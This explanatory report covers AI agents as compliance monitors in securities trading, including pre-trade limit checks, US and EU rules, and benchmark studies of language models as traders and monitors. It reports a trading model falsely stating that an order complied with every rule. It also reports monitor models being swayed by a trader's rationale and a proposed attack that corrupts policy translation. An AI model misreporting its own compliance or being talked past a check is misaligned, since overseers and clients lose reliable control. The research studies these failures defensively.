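# AI agents as compliance monitors in securities trading: oversight, escalation to humans and accountability

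## How trading firms check for violations and where AI agents come in

Firms that trade securities have to obey several layers of rules. The law forbids market manipulation and insider dealing. A client's contract may cap how much of a fund can be invested in one company, or rule out tobacco shares. The firm also has its own policies, such as limits on what its staff may buy for themselves. Compliance monitoring means checking orders, positions and completed trades against these rules, and firms have used software for part of this work since at least the 1990s. By early 2026 some had begun to try AI agents for it. A compliance agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that checks orders, positions or trades against rules and acts on the result with some autonomy.

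### The path of one order

Suppose a portfolio manager at an asset management firm wants to buy 200,000 shares in a chemicals company for a pension fund. The manager enters the order in the firm's order management system, the software that records orders and client holdings. The system then runs pre-trade checks, which compare the order with legal limits, the client's mandate (the written agreement on what the manager may buy) and the firm's own prohibitions. If the order passes, it goes to the firm's trader, who decides when, how and through which broker to buy the shares, but not which shares to buy.

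The broker's software then checks whether the client has enough credit and whether the price or size looks like a typing error. It usually can't check the order against the pension fund's mandate, because the broker hasn't seen it. An algorithm may then split the order into hundreds of small ones and send them to one or more exchanges over several hours. Each exchange applies its own controls, matches the orders it accepts with sellers and reports the trades. A retail customer's order starts in the broker's app, so it doesn't go through an asset manager's checks.

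Once the trades are done, the asset manager's system recalculates the fund's positions. It has to do this even on days without trading, because a rise in one share's price can push a holding over its limit. Surveillance, which checks past orders and trades for signs of market abuse or other breaches, also begins at this stage. Brokers run it on their clients and their own staff, often overnight, and cancelled orders matter as much as completed ones. Exchanges and regulators run surveillance across many firms.

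Nobody in this chain sees all the relevant information. The asset manager has the mandate and its employees' messages, but it can't see other firms' orders. The broker sees orders from many clients but knows little about why the clients placed them. An exchange sees all the orders on its own market but none of the conversations behind them. A person who places misleading orders through one broker and takes the profit through another can therefore avoid suspicion at both.

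### Traders, supervisors and compliance officers

Traders usually answer to a supervisor, often the head of their trading desk, rather than to the compliance department. The supervisor has authority over them and legal responsibility for their conduct. A compliance officer advises on the rules and monitors whether people follow them, but may have no power to give a trader orders. So the person who finds a problem and the person who can discipline someone for it are often different people.

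In the United States, the duty to supervise comes partly from Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA's *GenAI* explains that the rule requires a firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business. If the firm relies on generative AI in that system, its procedures may need to address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. The software, whether a few lines of code or an agent, has only the powers the firm gives it and carries no legal responsibility.

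In smaller firms, one person often holds several roles. Of the 411 investment advisers in the Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026), 45% had two to five people in their compliance programme, and about 60% of chief compliance officers also held another job, such as finance chief or general counsel. Smaller firms have the most to gain from software that does a compliance analyst's work, but they also have the fewest people to check it.

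### Arithmetic, lists and judgment

Firms can detect some violations with arithmetic alone, and anyone with the right numbers will get the same answer. For example, if a fund is worth $200 million and its mandate allows at most 5% in any one company, it can hold up to $10 million of that company's shares. If it already holds $7 million and orders $4 million more, the order would break the limit.

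Firms can catch other violations with a simple lookup. A restricted list, for example, names the securities that a firm forbids itself or its staff to trade, often because the firm has inside information about the company (its bankers may be advising on a merger). The check can fail if somebody updates the list late, or if the order is for an option or a subsidiary's bond and the software doesn't connect it with the company on the list.

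Manipulation and insider dealing are harder to check for because they depend on the trader's purpose or knowledge. Spoofing, a common form of manipulation, means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that other traders see demand that does not exist. But market makers, who quote buying and selling prices all day, also cancel most of their orders, for legitimate reasons. In insider dealing, the trade may look ordinary. It is illegal because of what the buyer knew, and the evidence for that is in messages, meeting records and the timing of news.

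Some rules fall between these groups. A mandate that excludes companies with "significant" revenue from weapons seems to need only a list, but somebody first has to decide what counts as significant. Compliance staff have traditionally made that judgment once, when they turned the mandate into code. The code then applies the same judgment every time it runs, even if the judgment was wrong.

### Alerts and their errors

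When software finds a possible violation, it raises an alert, which marks the order, position or trade. Escalation means sending that alert to a person with the authority to decide on it. Describing how well a system does this takes at least two numbers, as a made-up example shows.

A broker handles 10,000 orders in a day, and 20 of them break a rule. Its software raises 100 alerts, of which 15 mark real violations and 85 are false. Precision, the share of alerts that mark a real violation, is 15%. Recall, the share of real violations that receive an alert, is 15 out of 20, or 75%, so the software misses five violations. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, because software that never raised an alert would classify 99.8% of the orders correctly. The broker could loosen the triggers and catch 19 of the 20 violations, but if that takes 400 alerts, precision falls below 5% and the staff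 have four times as many alerts to read.

A firm can measure precision by reviewing its alerts, but recall is much harder to measure because nobody has a list of the violations the software missed.

Suppose one of the 100 alerts concerns an order for a share on the restricted list. A block refuses the order, so it never reaches the market. A hold pauses it until a person releases or rejects it. If a supervisor learns that the company came off the list that morning and lets the order through, that is an override. If surveillance picks up a trade the next day, the firm can only investigate it and, where necessary, report it.

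CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Is Cutting Financial Risk Management Costs* reports that false alerts were the top challenge in a survey of senior surveillance and compliance staff by 1LoD, a conference and research company. 52% of firms called false alerts highly significant, compared with 41% for tight budgets.

### What earlier software did and what an agent adds

Automated checking dates back to at least 1999, when *Automated compliance systems* (Ackerman, Mounts and Thomas) reviewed the benefits and limitations of software that compared trades with regulatory and client limits before execution. Most such software consists of fixed-rule checks, ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same input. Trade surveillance long worked in much the same way. AI News' *Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank test agentic AI for trade surveillance* lists the typical triggers: a trade over a certain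 size, a departure from a benchmark, or a match with a known risk pattern.

Rule-based checks work well for position limits. They work less well for manipulation because markets are complex and manipulators change their methods, as regulators told IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, in a 2024 survey. By then, some firms had added machine learning, meaning statistical models that pick out unusual patterns in large amounts of data. These models can notice behaviour that no one wrote a rule for, but they still produce alerts that a person has to investigate.

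Language models change this investigation step the most. Say an alert shows that an employee bought shares two days before a takeover bid. A human analyst would open the order records, search the employee's chats and emails, check when the company went on the restricted list, look for public news that could explain the purchase, and write up the case. An agent can follow the same steps, querying each system and using the result to choose the next query, then draft the case with links to the evidence. It can also read a client's mandate as prose, so it can at least try to check clauses that nobody managed to code. If the firm allows it, the agent can also close the alert, ask the employee for an explanation, or put a hold on the next order.

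A language model may give different answers to the same question on different runs, unlike a fixed-rule check, which is repeatable. Letting agents act is also contentious, and FINRA's latest suggestions to firms include keeping agents out of trading systems altogether.

On 27 January 2026, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents were moving from discussion into "early practical deployment". He described six types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore, grouped by use: conversation, software development, fraud detection, trade and money-laundering surveillance, process automation, and trade execution. Surveillance agents "autonomously monitor alerts or trading activity" for market manipulation, insider trading and other prohibited practices, with varying levels of human oversight.

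That definition covers two different jobs, monitoring alerts and examining the trading itself. An agent that monitors alerts sorts the output of the existing software. In the example above, it might correctly dismiss 60 of the 85 false alerts and wrongly dismiss one of the 15 real ones. People would then read 39 alerts instead of 100, and precision would rise from 15% to about 36%. But recall would fall from 75% to 70%. An agent that only sorts alerts can't raise recall, because the five violations the software missed produced no alerts. Only an agent that examines the trading itself can find those, and it has to examine far more data.

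### How many firms use AI for this

A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), which covers the report FINRA published on 7 December 2026. That figure includes all uses, so a broker whose staff condense research notes with a chatbot counts the same as a broker with an agent on its surveillance desk. In its guidance for 2026, FINRA named summarising documents and extracting information from them as the most common use.

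Other broad figures vary widely with who was asked and what counted as use. In the Investment Adviser Association's survey, from April and May 2026, 80% of firms had formally adopted AI tools of some kind. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, drew on a summer 2025 survey of 732 firms, in which 53% of investment firms and investment managers had no AI use case, even in development. Firm size explains much of the variation. Across ESMA's sample, 96% of large firms used AI or planned to.

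Figures for compliance alone are scarcer. The French markets regulator, the AMF (2026), lists compliance among the main uses of AI at asset managers and investment firms, and market abuse detection among those at market infrastructures such as exchanges, but gives no percentage for either. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of firms with mature AI programmes used or were piloting AI in regulatory compliance, against 34% of the rest, but its sample includes lenders and payment companies as well as securities firms. In IOSCO's 2024 work, 23% of 184 market participants reported current or near-term use for regulatory purposes, a category that combines trade surveillance with money-laundering and identity checks. IOSCO also found that 53% of the 30 regulators and self-regulators it asked had seen brokers use AI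 for surveillance and fraud detection, or thought they soon might, but this figure doesn't show how many brokers were involved.

Only one figure covers surveillance alone, and it is weak evidence. Shadow AI Watch, a small website, reports that 16% of 300 respondents had fully deployed AI across their surveillance function. The figure appears to come from a survey by eflow, a surveillance software vendor. RegTech Analyst's *69% of firms warn AI will drive compliance risks in 2026* describes that survey as covering 300 senior compliance decision makers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region. The vendor has a commercial interest in the result, and "AI" in the survey may not mean agents.

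AI agents have spread quickly in finance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of firms were piloting or using them for some purpose, and more than half of those firms were still at the pilot stage. Neither figure is specific to agents that monitor trading. A 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority includes questions about agentic AI, and Whittaker, in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, expected results by the end of the year.

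Few firms have described their own systems publicly, but Deutsche Bank's head of technology, Bernd Leukert, spoke about the bank's in Bloomberg Law's *Deutsche Bank, Goldman Look to AI to Flag Trader Misconduct* (2026). In February 2026 the bank was developing a large language model with Google Cloud to spot anomalies in orders, trades and market moves. According to PYMNTS's *Deutsche Bank and Google Build AI Agents to Patrol Trading*, the system will flag anomalies to a human compliance officer, who can investigate further. The bank also plans to use the technology to monitor traders' and salespeople's communications and catch, for example, someone forwarding confidential information to a personal email address.

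## Checking an order before it reaches the market

Deutsche Bank's system looks at orders and trades that people have already placed, but a pre-trade check holds the order until the check is finished. Speed therefore matters much more in pre-trade checks than in surveillance, and an error either lets a violation through or stops a lawful trade.

### The steps of a check

The software first collects the details of the order: the fund, the security, the number of shares and the price. It also needs the fund's holdings, its open orders (those sent but not yet filled or cancelled), recent prices, the restricted list and the limits from the client's mandate. These inputs often sit in different systems with different delays, so the prices may be a few seconds old while the holdings date from last night.

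Then it runs the tests. Some are lookups, such as whether this trader may deal in this security or whether the issuer is on the restricted list. Others compare the order's price and size with recent trading to catch typing errors. Position limits need the most data, because the software has to work out what the fund would own if the order went through. For a limit on a single issuer, the order passes if

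holding + open buy orders + new order ≤ limit × value of the fund.

The software then passes, holds or blocks the order. A firm might block any order for a restricted share but only hold one that slightly exceeds a limit, since a person may know that another order is about to be cancelled. The software records the order, the inputs and their times, the version of each rule and the result. Without a record of the inputs used, nobody can tell later whether the rule was wrong or the data was old.

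### A 5% limit and an order for $0.6 million

The $200 million fund in the earlier example has a 5% limit, which allows it $10 million of any one company's shares. This time it already holds $9.2 million of a company's shares and has $0.5 million of buy orders open for more. The manager sends another buy order for $0.6 million. If the software adds only the new order to the holding, it gets $9.8 million and passes the order. If it also counts the open orders, it gets $10.3 million, and the order fails.

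Counting open orders is safer, but it sometimes stops an order that would have been fine. The $0.5 million order might never fill, for example because the share price rises above the manager's maximum, so a hold suits this case better than a block. But a cautious check ignores open sell orders until they fill, because the fund still owns the shares.

The same weakness appears when a trader splits an order. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a check that refuses an order for 60 lots but accepts six orders for 10 lots at the same price, because it looks at each order separately.

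Even a check that counts open orders can fail when two orders arrive at once. Suppose the fund holds $9.2 million and has no open orders, and two managers each send an order for $0.6 million at the same moment. Each check starts from the same holding and calculates $9.8 million, so both orders pass, and the fund could end up with $10.4 million. To prevent this, the software has to check orders for the same fund one at a time and reserve room under the limit for each order that passes. A slow check then delays every later order for that fund.

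Stale prices cause a different error. If the share has risen 5% since last night's close, the holding is worth $9.66 million, not $9.2 million. The new order would take it to $10.26 million, which is over the limit even with no open orders. The limit has also risen, but only by about $23,000, because the fund is worth more. Software that still uses last night's price calculates a holding of $9.8 million after the order and passes it.

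A holding can exceed the limit without any order. If the fund holds $9.8 million of a share that rises 4% and nothing else changes, the holding reaches about 5.1% of the fund. Withdrawals can also cause a breach. If clients take out $8 million in cash, the fund shrinks to $192 million and the limit falls to $9.6 million. Only the daily recalculation of positions can detect these breaches, and the mandate may give the manager some time to correct them. Meanwhile, the pre-trade check has to block further purchases but allow sales. If it blocked every order that left the holding above 5%, it would also block a small sale that brought the holding closer to the limit.

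### What the American and European rules require

The two main rules on pre-trade controls mostly protect brokers from ruinous losses and markets from disorder. They are not about limits like the 5% one, which the asset manager checks, though both kinds of check often use the same arithmetic.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through that access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*.

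The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The controls must also stop orders that fail a legal requirement that applies before entry, and orders in securities that the person placing them may not trade. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

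The rule also requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with one exception. A broker may pass specific regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker, if that customer has better access to the end client and can apply the controls more effectively. This requires a written contract and a thorough review beforehand. The first broker may not pass on the credit and capital controls, and it keeps overall responsibility even for the controls it does pass on.

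The EU's counterpart is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which covers investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that trading can count as algorithmic if a computer algorithm determines any aspect of an order beyond its routing or its processing after the trade.

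RTS 6 specifies the controls in more detail than the American rule does. Article 15 requires maximum order values, maximum order sizes, a cap on the number of messages a firm sends to the market, and price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range. The firm must also block orders from traders who lack permission to trade the instrument and orders that risk breaching the firm's risk thresholds. After a strategy has been executed a set number of times, it must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on.

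Under RTS 6, open orders also count towards the limits, because the firm must "immediately include all orders sent to a trading venue" in the calculation. The American text specifies only that the credit and capital thresholds apply "in the aggregate". Article 15 of RTS 6 allows a firm to send a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

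Article 20 sets a standard close to "direct and exclusive control". It requires a firm that gives clients electronic access to a market to run their orders through its own pre-trade controls. The firm may use software from a third party or the exchange, but only the firm may set or change the limits.

The United Kingdom carried RTS 6 into its own law when it left the EU. Within the EU, ESMA (2026) published a supervisory briefing in February on areas where national regulators had applied the rules differently, including pre-trade controls. The briefing also touches on AI. It is not binding, but *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

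### Whether the law demands certainty

Neither rule mentions language models, but Rashie (2026) argues in *Type-Checked Compliance* that the American rule bars their use as the safety filter on a trading agent's orders. Language models are probabilistic, so even one that blocks 99.9% of non-compliant trades might miss the next one. Rashie concludes that a firm relying on one can't guarantee compliance and so fails the standard of "exclusive control".

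The rule's text doesn't support that reading. "Direct and exclusive control" settles who runs the controls. The exception that follows it is about handing some of them to a customer, which would make little sense if "exclusive" meant "infallible". How well the controls must work is a separate matter, and there the text keeps returning to "reasonably designed". It also tells brokers to review how effective their controls are and to fix problems promptly, so it assumes that there will be problems. (Rashie also presents the rule as a response to Knight Capital's loss of $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, but the SEC had adopted it almost two years earlier.)

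The argument still has some force for numerical limits, where a better tool exists. For the broker with 10,000 orders a day, 20 of which break a rule, a filter that catches 99.9% of violations would miss one about every 50 trading days. If the rule is a credit threshold, a single line of ordinary code misses none, provided its inputs are right, and costs almost nothing to run. A broker that chose the filter instead might struggle to defend its design as reasonable. The argument is much weaker for rules that nobody can write as arithmetic.

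The word "exclusive" could also be a problem for a reason Rashie doesn't give. Many firms would rent a model from a supplier, which may be able to change how the model behaves. A broker that can't prevent or even notice such a change would find it hard to say that the control is exclusively its own.

### Turning a mandate into code

Rashie instead proposes keeping the language model out of the decision on each order. Compliance officers would write their policies in plain English. Aristotle, an AI model made by the company Harmonic, would translate them into Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. When a trading agent proposes an order, the software turns "this order complies with the policy" into a mathematical statement. The order goes through only if Lean's checker verifies a proof of that statement. Otherwise the system blocks the order and logs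 the reason.

This check gives the same answer every time, like any fixed-rule check. But the proof only shows that the order complies with the code, and the code may not match the intended policy. In the example of the $200 million fund, a translation that left out open orders would still compile. Lean would then correctly prove that $9.8 million is less than $10 million, and the order would pass.

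Rashie's own sample policy is ambiguous: "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." The limit might apply to each trade or to the day's total. "Available" might mean the capital at the start of the day or what is left after earlier trades. Under the loosest reading, a firm with $100 million could send twenty orders for $9 million each. Lean cannot be used to determine which reading the compliance officer intended.

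Rashie calls the gap between policy and code "formalization drift" and discusses it mainly as a form of attack, in which someone plants text that leads Aristotle to treat a forbidden action as permitted. An accidental misreading would do the same damage. The paper proposes a fixed table that ties each financial term to one symbol in the code, and a trial period in which the system checks orders without blocking them while the firm compares its decisions with those of human reviewers. Rashie presents these safeguards as a plan and reports no error rate for translated trading policies, so the paper has no measurements to support its promise of a system "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations".

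Still, an error in code is easier to find and fix than an error in a model's judgment. A compliance officer can test the code on awkward cases, such as the order for $0.6 million, before anyone relies on it. The code also applies the same rule to every order, so an error has to be corrected only once.

Using a language model directly is most justified where a mandate is ambiguous. Suppose a mandate excludes companies with "significant" revenue from weapons, and the chemicals company from the earlier example buys a small maker of propellant for ammunition. A list from January won't show the change. A model that reads company announcements could detect that 6% of sales now come from propellant, hold the order and refer it to a person to decide whether that is significant. It could also set out how it interpreted the clause.

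So far, that is little more than a reason to try it. The model's answers can vary from run to run, so it might treat two clients with identical mandates differently. The tests of order checking described below use only rules that code can express, so they don't measure how well models handle vague rules.

### How well language models check orders

In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models apply rules that can be written as code. They built a simulated market in which ordinary code decides whether each order may go through, so every order has a known right answer. They ran one experiment with models as traders and another with models as compliance monitors.

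In the trading experiment, each model started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten simulated days. The experiment used rules that imitated those of the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong, plus two invented sets, one lax and one strict. On average, the code rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. There is no comparable figure for the fourth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because too many of its sessions broke off.

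These rates are an imperfect measure of whether the models can follow rules. The prompts left out the cap on leverage and the shares bought earlier that day, which some rule sets forbid reselling until the next day, so the traders couldn't have foreseen some of the rejections. When Luo and colleagues supplied the missing figures, the rates barely changed (from 7.7% to 7.8% for Astra and from 12.0% to 12.3% for Fable), but they ran too few sessions for the result to be conclusive. Astra's rate is also low partly because it sent no orders in about 42% of its sessions, and each of those counted as zero rejections.

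In an earlier run, the rules banned trading more than 10% away from the previous close of $102.30, which put the upper limit at $112.53. The price was $118.10. The older model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the stock had "surged 15.4%" and was far outside the band. It still tried to sell 900 shares and wrote that the order complied with every constraint, but the code blocked it.

Even if a trading agent says it has followed the rules, its orders still need a separate check. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 22 options-trading systems that can place orders and found that only 10 enforced a pre-trade limit outside the model.

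In the audit study, Luo and colleagues tested whether a second language model could do the separate checking. They took 256 orders that DeepSeek V4 Pro had placed and asked four models whether each should go through. The code had accepted half of the orders and rejected the other half, and a false acceptance means passing an order that the code had rejected. The models saw the orders in four versions. The first gave the rules, the portfolio and the order. The second added the trader's rationale (its reasoning and its statement about compliance). The other two added either an instruction to check each limit explicitly or the code's own decision.

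| Share of inadmissible orders accepted | Rules, portfolio and order | With the trader's rationale | With rationale and instruction to check | With rationale and the code's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

The models almost never rejected a good order. Across the first three versions, Astra did so twice, Flash once, and the other two models never. But 128 good orders are too few to show that a model is safe to use for screening a busy desk's orders. A model that makes no mistakes on them could still have a true error rate of around 2%. At that rate, it would stop about 200 lawful orders a day at the broker with 10,000 daily orders.

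Missing figures don't seem to explain the false acceptances, because the monitors, unlike the traders, received the portfolio, the order and the numerical limits at full precision. Luo and colleagues don't print the wording of the rules they showed the models, which matters because the errors were concentrated on particular rules. No model accepted an order that broke the price band or the ban on same-day resale. Nearly all the false acceptances were orders for which the trader had too little cash or too few shares. In the first version, Fable accepted 6 of 32 such orders, and Kimi accepted 23 of the 29 on which it gave a valid answer.

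The simplest explanation is that the models didn't multiply the price by the number of shares. Code can easily check whether 900 shares at $118.10 cost more than the cash in the account, but a language model may not do the calculation at all. Another possibility is that the rules never said plainly that a trader can't spend more cash than it has, and some models treated borrowing as allowed. Flash's results hint at this, because it accepted 17 of 31 orders even when it was shown that the code had rejected them for lack of cash or shares. Either way, a fixed-rule check would have caught all of these orders.

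The averages in the table therefore depend heavily on the mix of violations, and Luo and colleagues used equal numbers of four kinds. A firm whose bad orders mostly broke price bands might have no false acceptances, while one whose bad orders mostly exceeded the available cash might have most of them accepted.

The trader's rationale made a clear difference only for Claude Fable. Its false acceptances rose from 8 of 128 orders (6.25%) to 19 (14.84%), even though it was prompted to treat the rationale as a claim to check. The instruction to check cash, holdings and each limit in turn cut its false acceptances to 2 (1.56%). For the other three models, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

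A firm could therefore withhold the trader's explanation from the compliance agent until the agent has checked the numbers, and it could specify which numbers to check. Specifying the numbers worked for only one of four models, so the firm would have to test this on the model it uses. Once someone has written a full list of comparisons, code can usually do them with little extra work.

### Response times

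Even an accurate model may be too slow. Rashie estimates that a Lean check takes about 5 microseconds, while an extra call to a language model takes 500 milliseconds or more, at least 100,000 times as long. The 5 microseconds comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may use a computer system. A real trading policy might take longer to check, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. The fastest trading firms react to a price change within millionths of a second, so the price an order was meant to catch may be gone after half a second.

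Half a second is also optimistic for a model that reasons before it answers. Across all the ReguSim tasks, the models' average output per answer ranged from about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) for Astra to 2,950 for Flash. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, that takes about 3.5 to 30 seconds. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, also lists latency among the main obstacles for trading systems built on language models.

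High message volume adds to the problem. RTS 6 requires firms to stress-test their trading systems and pre-trade controls every year with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. Code can usually handle that load. A language model would need a great many copies running at once, and orders for the same fund would still have to queue so that each check could use the result of the one before.

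An asset manager could still use a language model. A pension fund's order that a trader will work over several hours can wait ten seconds, or ten minutes if a person needs to look at it. RTS 6 also gives firms five seconds to generate real-time alerts about trading already under way, a limit that a quick model could meet. A model could also do much of the reading before any order exists. It could go through mandates and company news overnight and propose changes to the exclusion list for a compliance officer to approve in the morning. The check on the order itself would then be a lookup that takes microseconds.

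### What a strict check costs the trader

ReguSim's monitors only gave opinions on past orders. Nandi and colleagues tested what happens when fixed-rule checks block a trading agent's orders and the agent has to keep trading. They ran 1,680 sessions in a simulated market with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute for twelve minutes, the model received market data, its own orders and the reasons for any rejections, then sent new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker.

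The stricter of the two sets of checks, called gates, refused an order if it was very large compared with the quantity on offer in the market, would put the agent's quotes at a third price level on the same side, would take the agent's total open orders on one side over a cap, or would trade against the agent's own order. Trading against its own order, known as a self-match, can look like wash trading, a form of manipulation that creates a false impression of activity.

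The agents never triggered a conduct alert while buying. As market makers, they triggered alerts only for self-matches, in which an agent trades with itself. Without a gate, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions and Haiku in 3 of 240, a total that includes sessions in which Haiku's instructions contained a reminder about conduct. With either set of checks, neither model traded with itself.

The zero was to be expected, since the gate refuses exactly the orders that cause self-matches. As Nandi and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether the agent has become more careful. Sonnet still submitted 16 such orders, which the gate stopped. A firm that wants to know how its trading agents behave therefore has to count refused orders as well as the remaining alerts.

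The gate also made Sonnet a less effective market maker. Its two-sided fills (the smaller of the amounts it bought and sold) fell by 3.2 lots per session, or about 15%. Most of this drop probably had nothing to do with self-matches. Of the gate's 89 rejections, 63 came from the limit on price levels and only 9 from the cap on total open orders. Market makers normally quote at several prices. Nandi and colleagues didn't test the self-match check alone, but their breakdown of rejections suggests that a firm could keep it and lose far less trading.

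They also tried a simpler remedy, a one-sentence reminder about conduct in the agent's instructions. In sessions without a gate, the reminder reduced Sonnet's self-matches from 10 in 30 sessions to 2, with no detectable loss of fills. Haiku, which rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, filled 2.8 fewer lots per session with it and showed no detectable benefit.

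## How accurately AI models detect market abuse

Most market abuse is visible only across a series of orders, unlike a self-match, which a gate can detect from a single order. Such a series also often has an innocent explanation. Firms therefore look for abuse mainly through surveillance, where a model may have minutes or hours to work.

### Five patterns and their innocent lookalikes

ReguBench, the surveillance test that Luo and colleagues published alongside ReguSim, covers five patterns: wash trading, spoofing, pump-and-dump, churning and marking the close.

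In wash trading, the same person is on both sides of a trade. A monitor looks for purchases and sales of similar size and price, close together in time, by one account or by accounts with the same owner. Shared ownership is hard to detect because a manipulator can use accounts in several names. Two funds run by the same company may also trade with each other by chance.

The usual signs of spoofing are a large order on one side of the market, a small trade by the same account on the other side, and then the cancellation of the large order. A market maker who updates quotes after a trade can leave a similar record.

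In a pump-and-dump scheme, a group buys a share and promotes it, then sells to the people persuaded to buy. A monitor looks for a burst of buying that lifts the price, followed by sales from the same accounts near the peak. A takeover rumour can produce the same price curve, so promotional messages may be better evidence than the trades.

Churning is an abuse of a client in which a broker trades the client's account far more than the client's goals justify, in order to earn commission. The main sign is high turnover with little change in holdings, though some clients ask for such trading. ReguBench counts only the repeated buying and selling and leaves out the relationship between broker and client.

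Marking the close means trading shortly before the market closes to move the closing price, which is used to value many funds and derivatives. A monitor looks for large late trades by someone who gains from the resulting price. Index funds also trade heavily then because they try to match the closing price.

None of these records shows why somebody traded. Nandi and colleagues note about their own alerts that the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, treats the intent to cancel as material in spoofing, and that a pattern of orders doesn't establish this intent. Repetition helps to show intent, because the same coincidence is unlikely to happen 200 times. Messages and information about who profited also help. A monitor that has only the orders can show that a case deserves investigation, but rarely more.

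### How an agent investigates an alert

Suppose surveillance software raises an alert because a trader bought 500 shares and, two seconds later, cancelled an order to sell 20,000. An agent would search the trader's messages and the news, as in the earlier takeover example. It would also check the trader's other orders that day, the state of the market at each moment and any trades in the same share by related accounts.

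Next the agent would look for innocent explanations, such as a client withdrawing the large order by chat message or news about the company coming out in those two seconds. If it finds none, it can compare the alert with the trader's habits. Cancelling large orders 40 times, nearly always just after a small trade in the opposite direction, is harder to explain than doing it once. The agent would then recommend closing or escalating the alert, and list the evidence on both sides along with anything it couldn't find.

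*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes an agent that works similarly on cybersecurity alerts. A language model plans the investigation and commits to a thesis. Ordinary software runs the searches, so no model can alter the evidence as it is retrieved. Another model call then challenges the thesis from a separate context, and a "Judge" either decides the case or orders another round of searches.

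Separating the thesis from the challenge may also help in trading. In the order-checking study by Luo and colleagues, Claude Fable accepted more bad orders after reading the trader's rationale, and a model that has just written an accusation could also be swayed by its own text. But security alerts often depend on whether something happened, such as whether a program ran, while a trading alert can depend on why the trader acted. An agent may therefore collect every available record and still not be able to settle the case.

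### The ReguBench test

ReguBench tests only one part of this work. The model receives a few trading records and decides whether one of them is manipulative. It can't search for messages or news.

Luo and colleagues generated 225 artificial trading scenarios and picked two manipulative and two innocent records from each, for a total of 900 targets. The model received each target, marked, with up to four records on either side and a short description of each pattern. The records listed the time, account, direction, size, price and, where available, the order's status. Neutral labels replaced the original account names, some of which gave away the account's role in the scenario.

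The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The broker in the first example, with 15% precision and 75% recall, would have an F1 of 25%.

Luo and colleagues compared the language models with two simpler detectors that used the same records. One applied hand-written rules. The other was a logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted set of numbers. It used 17 numbers calculated from the records, such as the size of the marked order and the share of orders cancelled, and learned the weights from 900 labelled targets in other scenarios. The language models received no labelled examples.

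| F1 | Wash trading | Spoofing | Pump-and-dump | Churning | Marking the close | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% | 80.6% | 36.6% | 66.4% | 52.5% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.0% | 75.9% | 43.5% | 65.2% | 58.5% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable | 73.4% | 83.5% | 45.5% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.6% | 74.9% | 71.4% | 68.0% | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| Hand-written rules | 76.4% | 83.4% | 51.8% | 85.3% | 53.1% | 70.0% |
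| Logistic regression | 81.3% | 100.0% | 76.8% | 88.0% | 100.0% | 89.2% |

These scores are weaker than they look. Because half the targets are manipulative, a detector that flagged every record would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%. Astra and Flash scored below that, and Fable and Kimi scored only about 3 and 4 points above it. The models did get some information from the records, which F1 understates because it gives no credit for clearing innocent ones. But the best two only matched a set of hand-written rules.

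Fable and Kimi reached nearly the same F1 in different ways. Kimi caught 91.7% of the manipulative records, but its precision was only 59.5%. Fable had 75.3% recall and 75.1% precision. (Its F1 is lower than both because Luo and colleagues calculated each measure separately for 45 groups of targets and then averaged.)

All four models did best on spoofing, where the order's cancellation is explicit in the record. Three did worst on pump-and-dump, where nine records may be too few to show a price rising and then falling.

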